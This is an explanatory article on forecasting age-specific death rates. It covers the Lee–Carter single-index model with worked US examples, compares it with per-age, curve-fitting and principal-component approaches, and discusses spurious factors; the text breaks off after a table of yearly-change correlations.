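# Lee–Carter factor models for forecasting death rates by age, compared with one model per age

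## What are age-specific death rates, and why is it hard to forecast them all together?

An age-specific death rate is the number of deaths at a given age in a year, divided by the person-years lived at that age in that year. Demographers arrange these rates in a table with a row for each age and a column for each year, and a mortality forecast adds columns for future years. Forecasters can fit a separate time-series model to each row, or they can extract one or a few series, called factors, that account for much of the rates' joint movement, and forecast only those. The best-known factor method, which Lee and Carter published in 1992, reduces the table to a single index with one value per year.

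### Deaths, person-years and logarithms

A person-year is one person living for one year, or two people living for half a year each. The *Methods Protocol for the Human Mortality Database* (Wilmoth, Andreev and colleagues, 2021), the manual for the main international collection of such data, gives a small example. One person dies in a cell of the table where people lived a total of about 1.1 person-years, so the death rate is 0.91. This calculation needs exact dates, which national statistics seldom include. The usual substitute for the exact person-years is the average of the population counts at the start and end of the year. Here the counts are 2 and 1, which gives 1.5 person-years and a rate of 0.67. The difference between the two methods is large with three or four people and generally small with millions. For a group of ages, the Human Mortality Database (2017) divides the group's total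 deaths by its total person-years.

The rates below are deaths per 1,000 person-years, converted from the log death rates in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper of the US Social Security Administration. The paper's US data cover 21 age groups from 1959 to 2002, with men and women combined.

| Age | 1959 | 2002 | Average fall per year |
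|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.3 | 7.0 | 3.1% |
| 5–9 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 2.7% |
| 15–19 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| 30–34 | 1.64 | 1.13 | 0.9% |
| 50–54 | 9.3 | 5.1 | 1.4% |
| 65–69 | 31.0 | 18.3 | 1.2% |
| 80–84 | 111 | 71 | 1.0% |
| 95 and older | 329 | 296 | 0.2% |

Forecasters nearly always work with the natural logarithm of the death rate. *Applying Time Series Models in Forecasting Age-Specific Fertility Rates* (Bell, 1988) gives the reasons for doing this with birth rates, which also apply to death rates. A forecast made in logarithms always converts back to a positive rate, whereas a straight line through the infant death rates of 1959 and 2002 would reach zero in about 2017. Logarithms also turn a constant percentage decline into a straight line, because the yearly change in the logarithm is approximately the percentage change in the rate. The infant log death rate fell from −3.60 in 1959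 to −4.96 in 2002, or 0.032 a year, which means the rate itself fell by 3.1 percent a year.

In 2002 the death rate at ages 95 and older was nearly 2,000 times the rate at ages 5–9, so the oldest ages would dominate a fit to the raw rates. Taking logs prevents this, but it gives a 10 percent error at age 7 the same weight as a 10 percent error at age 87, although far more people die at 87.

### The age profile and the life table

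Plotted against age, log death rates have much the same shape in most countries and years. They start high at birth, fall to a low in late childhood, jump in the late teens and then climb almost in a straight line. The Social Security data link the jump, called the "accident hump", to motor vehicle deaths. In 2002 the US rate at 15–19 was about three and a half times the rate at 10–14. Rates barely differed between the early and late twenties, a levelling that *Dynamic principal component regression* (2019) also reports for American women. From the early thirties to the late eighties, the 2002 rates rose by nearly 9 percent per year of age, so the risk of death doubled about every eight years.

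The shape is stable without being fixed. In 1959 the childhood low came at ages 10–14, and by 2002 it had moved to 5–9.

A life table converts one year's rates into a life expectancy. Wilmoth and colleagues begin by turning each death rate m into a probability q of dying within the year:

q = m / (1 + (1 − f)m)

Here f is the average fraction of the year that people who die in it live through. It is one half for each year of age except the first, when most deaths come soon after birth. For the US infant death rate of 2002, f is about 0.135 by their formulas, or seven weeks, and q is 0.00696. Of 100,000 newborns, 696 die in the first year and 99,304 reach their first birthday. All 100,000 together live about 99,400 person-years in that first year. The calculation repeats this for the survivors at each later age, adds up all the person-years and divides by 100,000.

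Applying the same steps to the 21 American age groups gives a life expectancy at birth of just under 70 years for 1959 and about 77 for 2002. Each figure is the average length of life if that year's death rates at every age stayed fixed, not a prediction for the babies born that year. Death rates have mostly kept falling.

Life expectancy is too coarse for many users, who need death rates by age. A pension system mostly pays people over 60 and mostly collects contributions from younger people, so the cost of a given gain in life expectancy depends on the ages at which death rates fall. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), on the finances of US old-age, survivors and disability insurance, lists mortality among its basic assumptions. The agency's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) set separate annual reductions in death rates for broad age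 groups. A life insurer loses money when customers die early and an annuity provider loses money when they die late, so each needs rates at its own customers' ages. Population projections need rates at every age, because the standard method moves each age group forward one year at a time and subtracts the expected deaths.

### The basic forecasting tools

The simplest way to forecast the log death rate at a single age is to fit a straight line to its history and extend the line. Bell objects that the fitting method treats the errors of successive years as unrelated, which is almost never true of such series. If the line passes well above or below the latest observation, the first few forecasts are likely to be bad, and the stated margins of error are usually unrealistic.

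A random walk with drift avoids the bad start. Each year's value is last year's plus a constant step (the drift, d) plus a random shock e:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + d + e(t)

The forecast is again a straight line, but it starts at the last observation. The estimate of d is the average yearly change, which equals the last observation minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. The observations in between affect only the estimated size of the shocks, not the point forecast.

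For US infants d is −0.0316, so the forecast made in 2002 for 2012 is a log rate of −5.28, or 5.1 deaths per 1,000 person-years. The yearly changes have a standard deviation of about 0.022. Shocks accumulate, and after h years the standard deviation of the forecast error is the yearly figure multiplied by the square root of h, which for ten years is 0.069. Two standard deviations either side make a forecast interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, here about 95 percent. Converted back from logarithms it runs from 4.4 to 5.9. (This treats the drift as known. Allowing for error in the drift would widen it somewhat.)

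An autoregression makes each value depend on a fraction of the one before:

y(t) = c + φ·y(t − 1) + e(t)

With φ between −1 and 1, the forecasts return to a long-run average, and their distance from it is multiplied by φ each year. Death rates have no such average, so forecasters usually apply the equation to the yearly changes in y. An unusually large fall this year then affects the forecast for next year, and the effect fades over the following years. If φ is zero, the model is again the random walk with drift.

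### More series than the data can support

The natural way to extend a single-age model to many ages is a vector autoregression, in which the value at each age depends on last year's values at every age. A change among people in their fifties could then inform the forecast for people in their sixties, and the forecasts for different ages would stay consistent with each other.

With 21 age groups, each of the 21 equations has 21 lag coefficients, for a total of 441. The US series in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* has 44 annual observations, which make 43 pairs of successive years. Each equation thus has 22 unknowns, counting the constant, to be estimated from 43 data points. The shocks add another 231 variances and covariances. Death rates at different ages also tend to rise and fall together, which makes it hard to tell which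 of the 21 earlier values help predict a given rate.

Testing such a model on past data is harder still. The working paper made its first test forecasts from data ending in 1979. For the United States, that leaves 21 years, or 20 pairs of consecutive years, which are too few to determine 22 unknowns. Even the full series is too short to fit the model to single years of age, because the 111 rates from age 0 to "110 and older" would require 12,321 lag coefficients.

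Bell had the same problem with births, and called it the dimensionality problem. A joint model of his 33 series needed 1,089 coefficients, but he had only 64 years of data. In their review of the field, *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, Booth and Tickle (2008) also describe high dimensionality as a major problem for forecasting by age.

Longer records are of limited help. The Swedish series has 253 annual observations, starting in 1751, but one set of coefficients probably does not describe both the eighteenth century and the present. The British series, which starts in 1841, includes two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Broader age groups make the problem smaller but lose detail that users wanted, and the 21 groups are already such a compromise.

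### A model per age, a curve, or components

One early way out was to ignore the links between ages. Per-age forecasting with a random walk with drift needs 21 drifts and 21 shock variances, which 44 years of data can supply. Such forecasts are not necessarily less accurate at any single age. The difficulty is that nothing holds the ages together. If each US age group continued at its average pace of 1959–2002, the infant death rate would drop below the rate at ages 20–24 in about 2082. Perhaps it will, but no one would have chosen that forecast deliberately. (Any method that produces straight lines with different slopes will run into this eventually, whether or not it models the ages separately.)

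Bell called this the consistency problem but was not very worried about it. When he forecast the age distribution of US births to 2020 one age at a time, the result lacked the smooth shape of the historical data, but the 67 percent intervals were wide enough to contain a smooth curve. He thought it was a bigger problem for some users that separate models provide no interval for a total. Errors at 21 ages partly cancel in the sum if they are unrelated and accumulate if they are shared, and separate models don't estimate how the errors are related. To address this, Denton, Feaver and Spencer later proposed fitting an autoregression to each age and then simulating the shocks jointly, using the correlations among the past errors.

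Curve fitting starts from the regular shape of the age profile. The forecaster picks a formula with a few parameters, fits it to each year's rates, and forecasts the parameters as time series. Heligman and Pollard's formula of 1980 is the standard example. It describes the odds of dying at age x, meaning the probability of death divided by the probability of survival:

q/(1 − q) = A^((x + B)^C) + D·exp[−E(ln x − ln F)²] + G·H^x

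The first term covers childhood and falls quickly after birth. The middle term is the accident hump, a bump centered on age F; D sets its height and E its narrowness. The last term produces the long rise in death rates through adulthood. It grows with each year of age by a constant factor H, which is about 1.09 in the US figures for 2002. Forecasters then need only eight series, one for each parameter, instead of 21 or 111, and the forecast rates are automatically smooth across ages.

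The approach had some success. McNown and Rogers (1989), in *Forecasting Mortality*, used it to project US death rates to 2000 and judged their medium-range forecasts sound by the standard tests. McNown and Rogers (1992) extended it to five leading causes of death, and the errors were satisfactory for most of them. For births, Bell, Long and colleagues (1988), in *Multivariate Time Series Projections of Parameterized Age-Specific Fertility Rates*, reduced 32 series to the four parameters of a scaled gamma curve, and the Census Bureau used a variant in its official projections.

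Several combinations of the Heligman–Pollard model's eight parameters can fit one year's data about equally well, so the estimates jump from year to year, with changes in some parameters offsetting changes in others. Forecasting the parameters separately may therefore produce an implausible curve and misleading intervals. Booth and Tickle found only one study, by Forfar and Smith in 1987, that had judged the model useful for forecasting. *Bayesian forecasting of mortality rates using latent Gaussian models* (2018) recounts how Sherris and Njenga forecast the eight parameters jointly in 2011 with a vector autoregression. This takes 64 coefficients per lag, whereas 21 age groups would take 441. In their cause-of-death work, McNown and Rogers instead used a related nine-parameter curve, held six parameters fixed and let only three change over time.

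A formula also cannot fit patterns it was not designed to include. Bell and colleagues found that the misfit between the curve and the data was harmless in long projections but spoiled forecasts one to five years ahead, until they forecast the misfit at each age as well. *Learning and forecasting of age-specific period mortality via B-spline processes with locally-adaptive dynamic coefficients* (2022) argues more broadly that the three components in formulas of the Heligman–Pollard type are generally too few to follow changes at particular ages and times.

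The third approach estimates the age patterns from the data. Each principal component is a fixed age pattern multiplied by a yearly score, with both calculated to reproduce as much of the table's variation as possible. The forecaster keeps the first few components, projects their scores, and rebuilds the rates at every age. Bell and Monsell applied this approach to mortality in 1991. Girosi and King (2007) describe Lee and Carter's method as the special case with one component, where a single yearly number determines how the rates in all 21 age groups change over time.

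## How does the Lee–Carter method turn a table of death rates into a forecast?

The Lee–Carter method models each log death rate as the usual value for that age plus an adjustment for the year. The adjustment is a yearly index shared by all ages, multiplied by a fixed sensitivity for each age. Forecasters project the index with a simple time-series model and use it to calculate the death rate at every age.

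### From several components to one

Demographers used principal components long before anyone forecast with them. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, trace the technique to Ledermann and Breas, who applied it to life tables from different countries in 1959. Forecasting with it began with birth rates. Bozik and Bell (1987), in *Forecasting Age Specific Fertility Using Principal Components*, used birth rates from 1921 to 1984 for white American women at each age from 14 to 46. They divided each year's rates by their sum, the total fertility rate, which separates the level of fertility from its spread across ages. Then they took logarithms and approximated the 33 series with four components.

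This left only the four yearly scores and the total fertility rate to forecast. The joint model of these five series had about a dozen lag coefficients, whereas a joint model of all 33 ages would have needed 1,089.

It was less clear how many components to keep. When Bozik and Bell plotted one year's birth rates against age, they could hardly tell a fit with four or five components from the data. The fit was worse for individual ages. At age 25, the typical error of the four-component approximation was 1.74 times the typical one-year error of a separate time-series model for that age, so the compression alone caused more error than a year of unpredictable change. Eight components reduced the ratio to 0.53. In a test with data up to 1980, most of the birth rates for 1981–84 fell inside the four-component model's 67 percent intervals, although the model missed a decline at ages 20 and 25.

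Bell and Monsell extended the method to death rates in 1991. In *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality*, Lee and Carter (1992) reduced it to one component, so they had only one series to forecast and didn't need a joint model. They also subtracted the average at each age first. Bozik and Bell had not, so their components had to reproduce the usual shape of the fertility curve as well as its changes. According to Girosi and King, these methods became widely used only after Lee and Carter simplified them.

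### One equation for all ages

The model is

log m(x,t) = a_x + b_x·k_t + e(x,t)

where m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The average age profile, a_x, is the average log death rate at each age over the fitting period. The mortality index, k_t, is one number per year that tracks the general level of mortality. The age sensitivity, b_x, is how strongly the log death rate at age x responds when the index changes. Whatever the other terms miss goes into e(x,t).

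If b is 0.5 at one age and 0.25 at another, a fall of 0.1 in the index lowers the death rate by about 5 percent at the first age and 2.5 percent at the second. The ratio between the two declines stays the same in every future year, however the index changes.

In a published comment on the 1992 paper, McNown counted the 23 age sensitivities and the index as 24 parameters of mortality change. Lee and Carter replied that the sensitivities stay fixed, so only the index, one number per year, needs forecasting. They conceded that their model takes 47 numbers to describe one life table, far more than McNown and Rogers's curve, but that curve still left three parameters to forecast.

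Different parameter values in the equation can give the same death rates, so the data alone cannot determine the parameters. For example, doubling every k and halving every b leaves the rates unchanged, as does adding 1 to every k and subtracting b_x from a_x at each age. Lee and Carter therefore require the b values to add up to 1 across ages and the k values to add up to 0 across years. The second constraint makes a_x the plain average of the log death rates at age x.

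Other constraints would work as well. Girosi and King make the squares of the b values add up to 1, which simplifies their algebra. Nielsen and Nielsen (2014), in *Identification and Forecasting in Mortality Models*, point out that two researchers with different constraints will get identical fits, but that some ways of extrapolating will give them different forecasts. A random walk with drift gives the same forecast whichever constraint is used. If one researcher's k values are twice as large, so is the drift, and the halved b values cancel the difference. An autoregression that pulls k back toward zero can give different forecasts, because the constraint determines which level of mortality corresponds to a k of zero.

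### Extracting the index

A small example shows the calculation. These are US log death rates for three age groups, from the data in *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, with the average of each row in the last column:

| Age | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.617 | −3.852 | −4.356 | −4.641 | −4.937 | −4.280 |
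| 40–44 | −5.603 | −5.579 | −5.881 | −5.996 | −6.039 | −5.819 |
| 70–74 | −3.061 | −3.134 | −3.304 | −3.430 | −3.529 | −3.292 |

Subtracting each row's average leaves a table of deviations. The task is then to find one b for each row and one k for each column whose products come as close as possible to the 15 deviations. The best values stand in the margins:

| Age | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | b |
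|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.664 | 0.428 | −0.075 | −0.361 | −0.656 | 0.572 |
| 40–44 | 0.217 | 0.241 | −0.061 | −0.177 | −0.220 | 0.223 |
| 70–74 | 0.231 | 0.158 | −0.013 | −0.138 | −0.238 | 0.206 |
| **k** | 1.135 | 0.790 | −0.141 | −0.654 | −1.129 | |

Lee and Carter find these values with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix calculation that expresses any table as a sum of layers. Each layer is a column of age values multiplied by a row of year values. The first layer approximates the whole table with the smallest sum of squared errors possible for a single layer. They keep that layer, rescale its age and year values to satisfy the constraint on b, and treat the remaining layers as error.

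It is also possible to reach the answer by trial and improvement. Start with any reasonable guess for b. The best k for a given year is then the sum of b times the deviation over all ages, divided by the sum of the squared b values. With the final b values, the calculation for 1960 is

k = (0.572 × 0.664 + 0.223 × 0.217 + 0.206 × 0.231) / 0.419 ≈ 1.135

Once every year has a k, regressing each age's deviations on k gives a better b for that age. Repeating the two steps until b and k stop changing gives the first layer of the SVD.

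Because the b values add up to 1, k is close to the sum of the year's deviations. For 1960 that sum is 1.11. So k is in logarithmic units, but its size depends on how many age groups are in the table, so values of k from different applications can't be compared.

The squared deviations add up to 1.532, and the squared errors after the fit to about 0.010, so one component explains 99.4 percent of the variation, although three age groups at ten-year intervals are an easy case. The largest error is at ages 40–44 in 1970, where the product of b and k is 0.176 and the actual deviation is 0.241. The death rate in that group rose slightly during the 1960s while the rates in the other two fell. The model cannot reproduce this because, with a positive b at every age, a single index moves all the fitted rates in the same direction.

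### Matching the number of deaths

Because the SVD minimizes errors in logarithms, the fitted rates don't quite reproduce the number of people who died in a given year. Lee and Carter correct this in a second stage. They hold a and b fixed and look for a new k in each year that satisfies

D(t) = Σ N(x,t) · exp(a_x + b_x·k_t)

where D(t) is the actual number of deaths in year t, N(x,t) is the population at age x, and the sum runs over all ages.

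Suppose each of the three age groups had one million person-years in 2000. The observed death rates then imply 38,885 deaths in total, and the fitted rates imply 39,049. Lowering k from −1.129 to −1.145 removes the difference. Most of the deaths are at ages 70–74, where the fitted rate was slightly too high, so that group largely determines the correction. At ages 40–44 the fitted rate was already too low, and the new k makes the error a little worse. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006), in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, say the adjustment partly offsets the effect of using logarithms, since it gives more influence to the ages with many deaths.

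The only death data the equation needs is the total number of deaths, so once a and b are available, a forecaster can estimate k for years without records of deaths by age, as long as there is a population count by age. Lee and Carter thought this would be essential for countries like China, where estimates of mortality by age might exist for only one or two years.

The second stage can also fail. If b is positive at some ages and negative at others, a higher k means more deaths in some age groups and fewer in others. The total number of deaths is then a U-shaped function of k, and Girosi and King show that the equation may have two solutions or none. This seldom happens with deaths from all causes, because death rates have fallen at nearly all ages in most countries. It is much more common with single causes of death, and Girosi and King advise against the adjustment in those cases. They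 do not consider it a defining feature of the method, and some researchers leave it out or adjust k to match life expectancy instead.

### Forecasting the index and converting it back

Lee and Carter tried several time-series models for k and chose the random walk with drift. They said that a different model might suit other data, but forecasters have used this one almost exclusively. The index k tends to fall by similar amounts each year, and Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), in *Thirty years on*, call it almost invariably linear.

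In the example, the unadjusted k falls from 1.135 to −1.129 over four decades, which gives a drift of −0.566 per decade. The forecast for 2010 is −1.129 − 0.566 = −1.695. Putting this value into the equation gives a log death rate for each age group:

- Age 0: −4.280 + 0.572 × (−1.695) = −5.25
- Ages 40–44: −5.819 + 0.223 × (−1.695) = −6.20
- Ages 70–74: −3.292 + 0.206 × (−1.695) = −3.64

Converted back from logarithms, these are about 5.2, 2.0 and 26.2 deaths per 1,000 person-years.

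The forecast interval is also calculated from the index, k. Its four ten-year changes have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an interval of two standard deviations either side of the 2010 forecast runs from about −2.2 to −1.2. This gives 3.9 to 7.0 deaths per 1,000 for infants and 23.6 to 29.1 at ages 70–74. Four changes are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the calculation ignores error in the drift. On a log scale, the infant interval is nearly three times as wide only because b is nearly three times as large for infants.

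Since every rate depends on the same k, the rates for all ages reach their low or high values together. Life tables calculated from the two ends of the range for k therefore give an interval for life expectancy, which separate models for each age cannot provide on their own.

The forecast intervals from this simple method omit error in the estimates of b and all the variation that the first component does not explain, according to *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*. Some demographers have criticized the intervals as implausibly narrow.

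### The 1992 forecast for the United States

Lee and Carter fitted the model to US death rates for 1933–1987, with men and women combined. The data put everyone aged 85 and over in one group. That was a problem for a long forecast because at least 30 percent of Americans could already expect to reach 85 at 1987 death rates. *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a set of course notes that reconstructs the application, describes how Lee and Carter extended the table to ages 105 and over. They relied on earlier findings that mortality rises more and more slowly with age after 80 to extend the average profile, and used the same value of b at all ages above 85.

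Lee and Carter then used total deaths to extend the index back to 1900 and forward to 1989. The longer series included the influenza epidemic of 1918, when mortality jumped and then returned to its earlier path. Treating the epidemic as an ordinary shock would have made every future year look more uncertain. They therefore gave it a dummy variable, a separate term in the equation that applies only to the epidemic, so that it would not affect the estimated size of ordinary shocks.

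Alho, the other commentator on the paper, thought the intervals would be more credible without the dummy. Epidemics can recur, as COVID-19 later showed. Lee and Carter saw good arguments on both sides, and suggested adding a disclaimer that their intervals did not reflect the risk of nuclear war or global environmental catastrophe either.

The course notes give the estimated drift in k as −0.365 a year and the standard deviation of the yearly shocks as 0.652. Because b sums to 1 over the 19 original age groups, this drift means that death rates fell by about 1.9 percent a year, taking a simple average across groups. A typical shock is nearly twice as large as a year's drift, so one year's change is weak evidence of the trend. Over ten years, the expected fall in k is 3.65, which is larger than the standard deviation of 2.06.

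*The Lee-Carter Model* (2017) puts the index at −11.05 in 1989, and 76 more years of drift take it to about −38.8 in 2065. By then the accumulated shocks have a standard deviation of about 5.7. The drift is also estimated, with a standard error of roughly 0.652/√89, or 0.07, which adds up to about 5.2 over 76 years. Together, the two sources give a standard deviation of about 7.7, so uncertainty about the drift widens the interval by roughly a third.

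The resulting forecast put US life expectancy at 86.05 years in 2065, a rise of 10.5 years. The 95 percent interval, which includes uncertainty about the trend, ran from 5.6 years below this figure to 3.9 years above it. It extends further below the forecast than above it because a given fall in k adds fewer years of life when death rates are already low.

In the life table of the time, 46 percent of people survived to age 80, and in the forecast for 2065, the same share survived to 90. About three quarters of the added years of life would come after age 65.

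The same relationship between k and life expectancy was a reason to forecast k rather than life expectancy itself. Life expectancy had risen more and more slowly over the twentieth century, and its yearly fluctuations had become smaller. The index k had fallen at a roughly constant rate with fluctuations of roughly constant size, which suits a random walk with drift much better. Time-series forecasts of life expectancy itself were substantially higher than the 86 years forecast from k and had far wider intervals.

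Government actuaries expected life expectancy to rise much less. For 2050, the course notes give a Lee–Carter forecast of 84.3 years, with an interval of 80.7 to 87.7, and a Social Security projection of 80.2, with bounds of 77.9 and 83.8. Lee and Carter worried that if their forecast was right, the agency would be unprepared for the number of old people relative to workers.

Fitting the model to between 30 and 90 years of data gave similar forecasts, although periods of 10 or 20 years produced some instability. Both commentators questioned the forecast's pattern across ages, and Lee and Carter agreed that the forecast rates for the teens and early twenties looked somewhat implausible. They suggested comparing the forecast with populations that already lived much longer, such as Sweden or parts of Japan, and perhaps adding those data to the table before estimating a and b.

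### Jump-off error

A Lee–Carter forecast starts from the fitted rates in the last year of data, not the observed ones, and the gap between them is called the jump-off error. In the example, the fitted log death rate at ages 40–44 in 2000 is −5.819 + 0.223 × (−1.129) = −6.071, while the observed value is −6.039. The forecast therefore starts about 3 percent too low, and the gap remains at every later date because the drift only adds further decline. This hardly matters in a 50-year forecast, where much larger errors are likely, but it may be most of the error in a forecast for next year.

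To correct it, forecasters replace a_x with the observed log death rates of the last year and reset k to zero in that year. The values of b and the drift don't change. For ages 40–44 the forecast for 2010 becomes −6.039 + 0.223 × (−0.566) = −6.165, instead of −6.197. The results for all three groups, in deaths per 1,000 person-years, are:

| Age | Observed 2000 | Fitted 2000 | Forecast 2010 | Corrected forecast 2010 |
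|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.18 | 7.25 | 5.25 | 5.19 |
| 40–44 | 2.38 | 2.31 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| 70–74 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 26.2 | 26.1 |

Matching the total number of deaths does not solve this problem, because errors at different ages can cancel in the total but remain in the individual rates. In the example, the matching slightly increased the gap at ages 40–44.

Lee and Carter knew about the correction in 1992 but decided against it because they were concerned that it would carry the peculiarities of a single year, such as a bad influenza season, through the whole forecast. Lee changed his mind after seeing how the US forecast performed. Booth and colleagues report that when Lee and Miller examined it in 2001, the fitted rates for 1989 were off by the equivalent of 0.6 years of life expectancy, and this was the main source of error in the forecasts for 1990–1997. The projected gain in life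 expectancy over those years was close to the actual gain.

In *The Lee-Carter Model*, a forecast from 1989 to 2013 is too optimistic for ages between about 20 and 50, because the age pattern of mortality in 1989 already differed from the model's. Starting from the observed 1989 rates produces much better results. Bell also found that this correction greatly improved short-term forecasts.

Lee and Carter's original concern still applies to small populations, where one year's death rates can vary a lot by chance. A compromise is to start the forecast from an average of recent years. De Jong and Tickle, for example, used the last two years of data and smoothed the rates across ages.

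## How closely do death rates at different ages move together?

A single index can replace 21 separate forecasts only if death rates at different ages move together. Over several decades they do. In 15 of 24 countries, one component accounts for at least 90 percent of the variation in men's death rates. But almost any set of series that trend for decades has a dominant component, even if they are unrelated, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. From one year to the next, US death rates at neighboring ages move closely together, but infants' death rates hardly move with those of people in their seventies.

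### Neighboring ages

*The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* gives the correlation in mortality between each age group and the next older one in 16 countries. A correlation of 1 means two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Of the 320 correlations, 275 are above 0.95.

The correlations are weakest at the oldest ages. The correlation between death rates at ages 90–94 and at 95 or older is below 0.95 in 13 of the 16 countries, and is lowest in Sweden, at 0.64. So few people lived that long, particularly in the earlier centuries of the Swedish data, that chance causes much of the variation in their death rates.

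In several countries, the correlation between neighboring age groups is also weak in the teens. It is only 0.80 between ages 10–14 and 15–19 in France and the United States. Between 1959 and 1970 the US death rate fell by 11 percent at ages 10–14 but rose by 18 percent at 15–19, where the accident hump begins.

Neighboring ages can be highly correlated without all ages sharing one factor. Suppose that each of 21 age groups has a correlation of 0.95 with the next, and that the correlation is multiplied by 0.95 with each further step. The youngest and oldest groups then have a correlation of only 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. If all the series vary equally, the first principal component still accounts for about 73 percent of the variation, even though only neighboring groups are directly linked.

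Economists have debated the same problem with bonds, whose returns are most alike when their maturities are close. *Detecting Spurious Factor Models* (He and Zhang, 2023) tested whether links between neighboring maturities alone could explain the apparent factors in the returns of 20 US bonds. It found strong evidence that they could not, so the bonds probably do have common factors, but showing this required testing the whole pattern.

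### What one component explains, by country and cause

Girosi and King measured how much of the variation in men's log death rates the first component accounts for in each country with more than 40 years of data. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Country | All causes | Tuberculosis | Cardiovascular disease | Homicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 98 | 97 | 87 | 74 |
| United States | 93 | 94 | 90 | 70 |
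| Sweden | 90 | 82 | 41 | 37 |
| Denmark | 70 | 67 | 39 | 31 |
| Iceland | 57 | 54 | 53 | 40 |

A second component raises the US figure for all causes from 93 to 97 percent, and a third raises it to 99. For Swedish homicide, three components reach only 57 percent. Girosi and King conclude that one component fits single causes of death much less often than it fits all causes combined, and that nobody can know in advance which countries and causes it will suit.

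Death rates at different ages move together partly because many influences on mortality affect people of every age. Nigri, Shang and Ungolo (2026), in *A Dirichlet-Multinomial-Poisson framework*, list pandemics, wars and medical advances as examples. Trends differ more between individual causes of death. Deaths from infectious diseases have fallen dramatically, while some other causes have persisted or increased. The death rate from all causes is the sum of the rates from each cause, so unusual movements in one cause have less effect on it.

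But an influence that reaches every age can affect some ages more than others, and the proportions between those effects can change over time. In 1917 the British death rate at ages 20–24 was seven and a half times its 1913 level, while the rate at 70–74 had barely changed. During the AIDS epidemic, the US death rate at ages 30–34 rose by about 17 percent between 1985 and 1994, while the rate at 70–74 fell by 11 percent. A single index cannot reproduce such opposite movements, just as it could not for ages 40–44 in the 1960s.

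Chance also lowers the figures in small populations. The number of deaths in an age group typically varies by about the square root of its expected value, so chance moves the death rate by about 5 percent in a typical year when 400 deaths are expected, and by about 50 percent when four are expected. Iceland had fewer than 300,000 people in 2000, and very few of its children die in any year. This variation is unrelated from one age to another, so no common factor can reproduce it.

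Girosi and King found no obvious relationship across the 24 countries between population size and the share of variation that one component accounts for, though they thought chance might matter in Iceland. Denmark and Finland each have a little over five million people, but one component accounts for 70 percent of the variation in Denmark and 92 percent in Finland.

### Unrelated series can look like one factor

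In 2009 the economist Harald Uhlig discussed a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly economic series. He generated unrelated artificial series that were as persistent as the real ones, and extracted factors from those too. According to *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024), the factors from the artificial series explained such a similar share of the variation that he first suspected a mistake in his code.

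Onatski and Wang (2021) proved in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that a few principal components account for nearly all the variation in a large set of unrelated random walks. The usual statistical criteria for choosing the number of factors also indicate that such data contain a few factors, even though the series share none.

A random walk accumulates its shocks, so most of its variation over a given period comes from slow movements, and it often ends far from where it began. Some random walks rise and others fall, by different amounts. A single smooth curve, multiplied by a different positive or negative number for each series, fits all of them fairly well. This fit reflects how each series behaves over time and is not evidence that the series are connected.

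With many series and many years, the sizes of the successive components are proportional to

1/π², 1/(2π)², 1/(3π)², …

These add up to 1/6, so the first component's share is

(1/π²) / (1/6) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61

The second component accounts for another 15 percent and the third for 7, bringing the total to 83 percent. The first component's yearly scores follow half a cosine wave, falling from their highest value at the start of the period through zero in the middle to their lowest at the end. The sign is arbitrary, so the curve could equally well rise. On a graph, it would look much like a Lee–Carter mortality index.

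A mortality table with 21 age groups is a fairly small set of series, but this makes little difference to the first component's average share of the variance. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (2017), a study of influenza evolution, found that this average is nearly the same however many dimensions a random walk has, although the share varies more from one simulated walk to another when there are fewer dimensions.

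Most of the mortality figures are well above 61 percent, but this does not prove that they reflect a real common factor, because unrelated series can also exceed 61 percent if they move more smoothly than a random walk. When the yearly changes in such series are themselves random walks, one component accounts for 96 percent of the variation, according to calculations by He and Zhang.

Death rates also drift steadily downward, which raises the share further. If every age group followed its own straight line, one component would fit the whole table perfectly, even if the ages had nothing else in common. The yearly scores would be the calendar years, and the age pattern would be the slopes. Girosi and King point out that the Lee–Carter forecast is itself a set of straight lines, one for each age.

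The contribution of the drift is easy to estimate. Over T years, a straight line with yearly step d has a variance of about (dT)²/12. A random walk without drift, with shocks of standard deviation s, has an average variance of about s²T/6. At ages 70–74, the US log death rate fell by 0.485 between 1959 and 2002, and its yearly shocks had a standard deviation of about 0.016. The two variances are therefore

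- line: 0.485² / 12 ≈ 0.0196
- shocks: 0.016² × 43 / 6 ≈ 0.0019

The line accounts for 91 percent of the total. The same calculation gives 98 percent for infants but only 54 percent at ages 30–34, where the shocks were larger and the overall decline was smaller. So steady declines at each age could account for most of the 93 percent that Girosi and King report for American men, even if the shocks at different ages were unrelated.

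In the United States, death rates fell in all 21 age groups between 1959 and 2002. If the rates were unrelated random walks with no drift, about half would have risen, so the shared decline is not due to chance. It is less clear whether death rates at different ages also depart from their trends together, as they must in a Lee–Carter model, which uses one series of shocks for all ages.

### Yearly changes

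Comparing yearly changes removes most of the effect of the trend. This table does so for four pairs of age groups, using the US log death rates for 1959–2002 in the Social Security working paper:

| Pair of age groups | Correlation of log death rates | Correlation of yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 65–69 and 70–74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 30–34 and 35–39 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0 and 70–74 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 30–34 and 70–74 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

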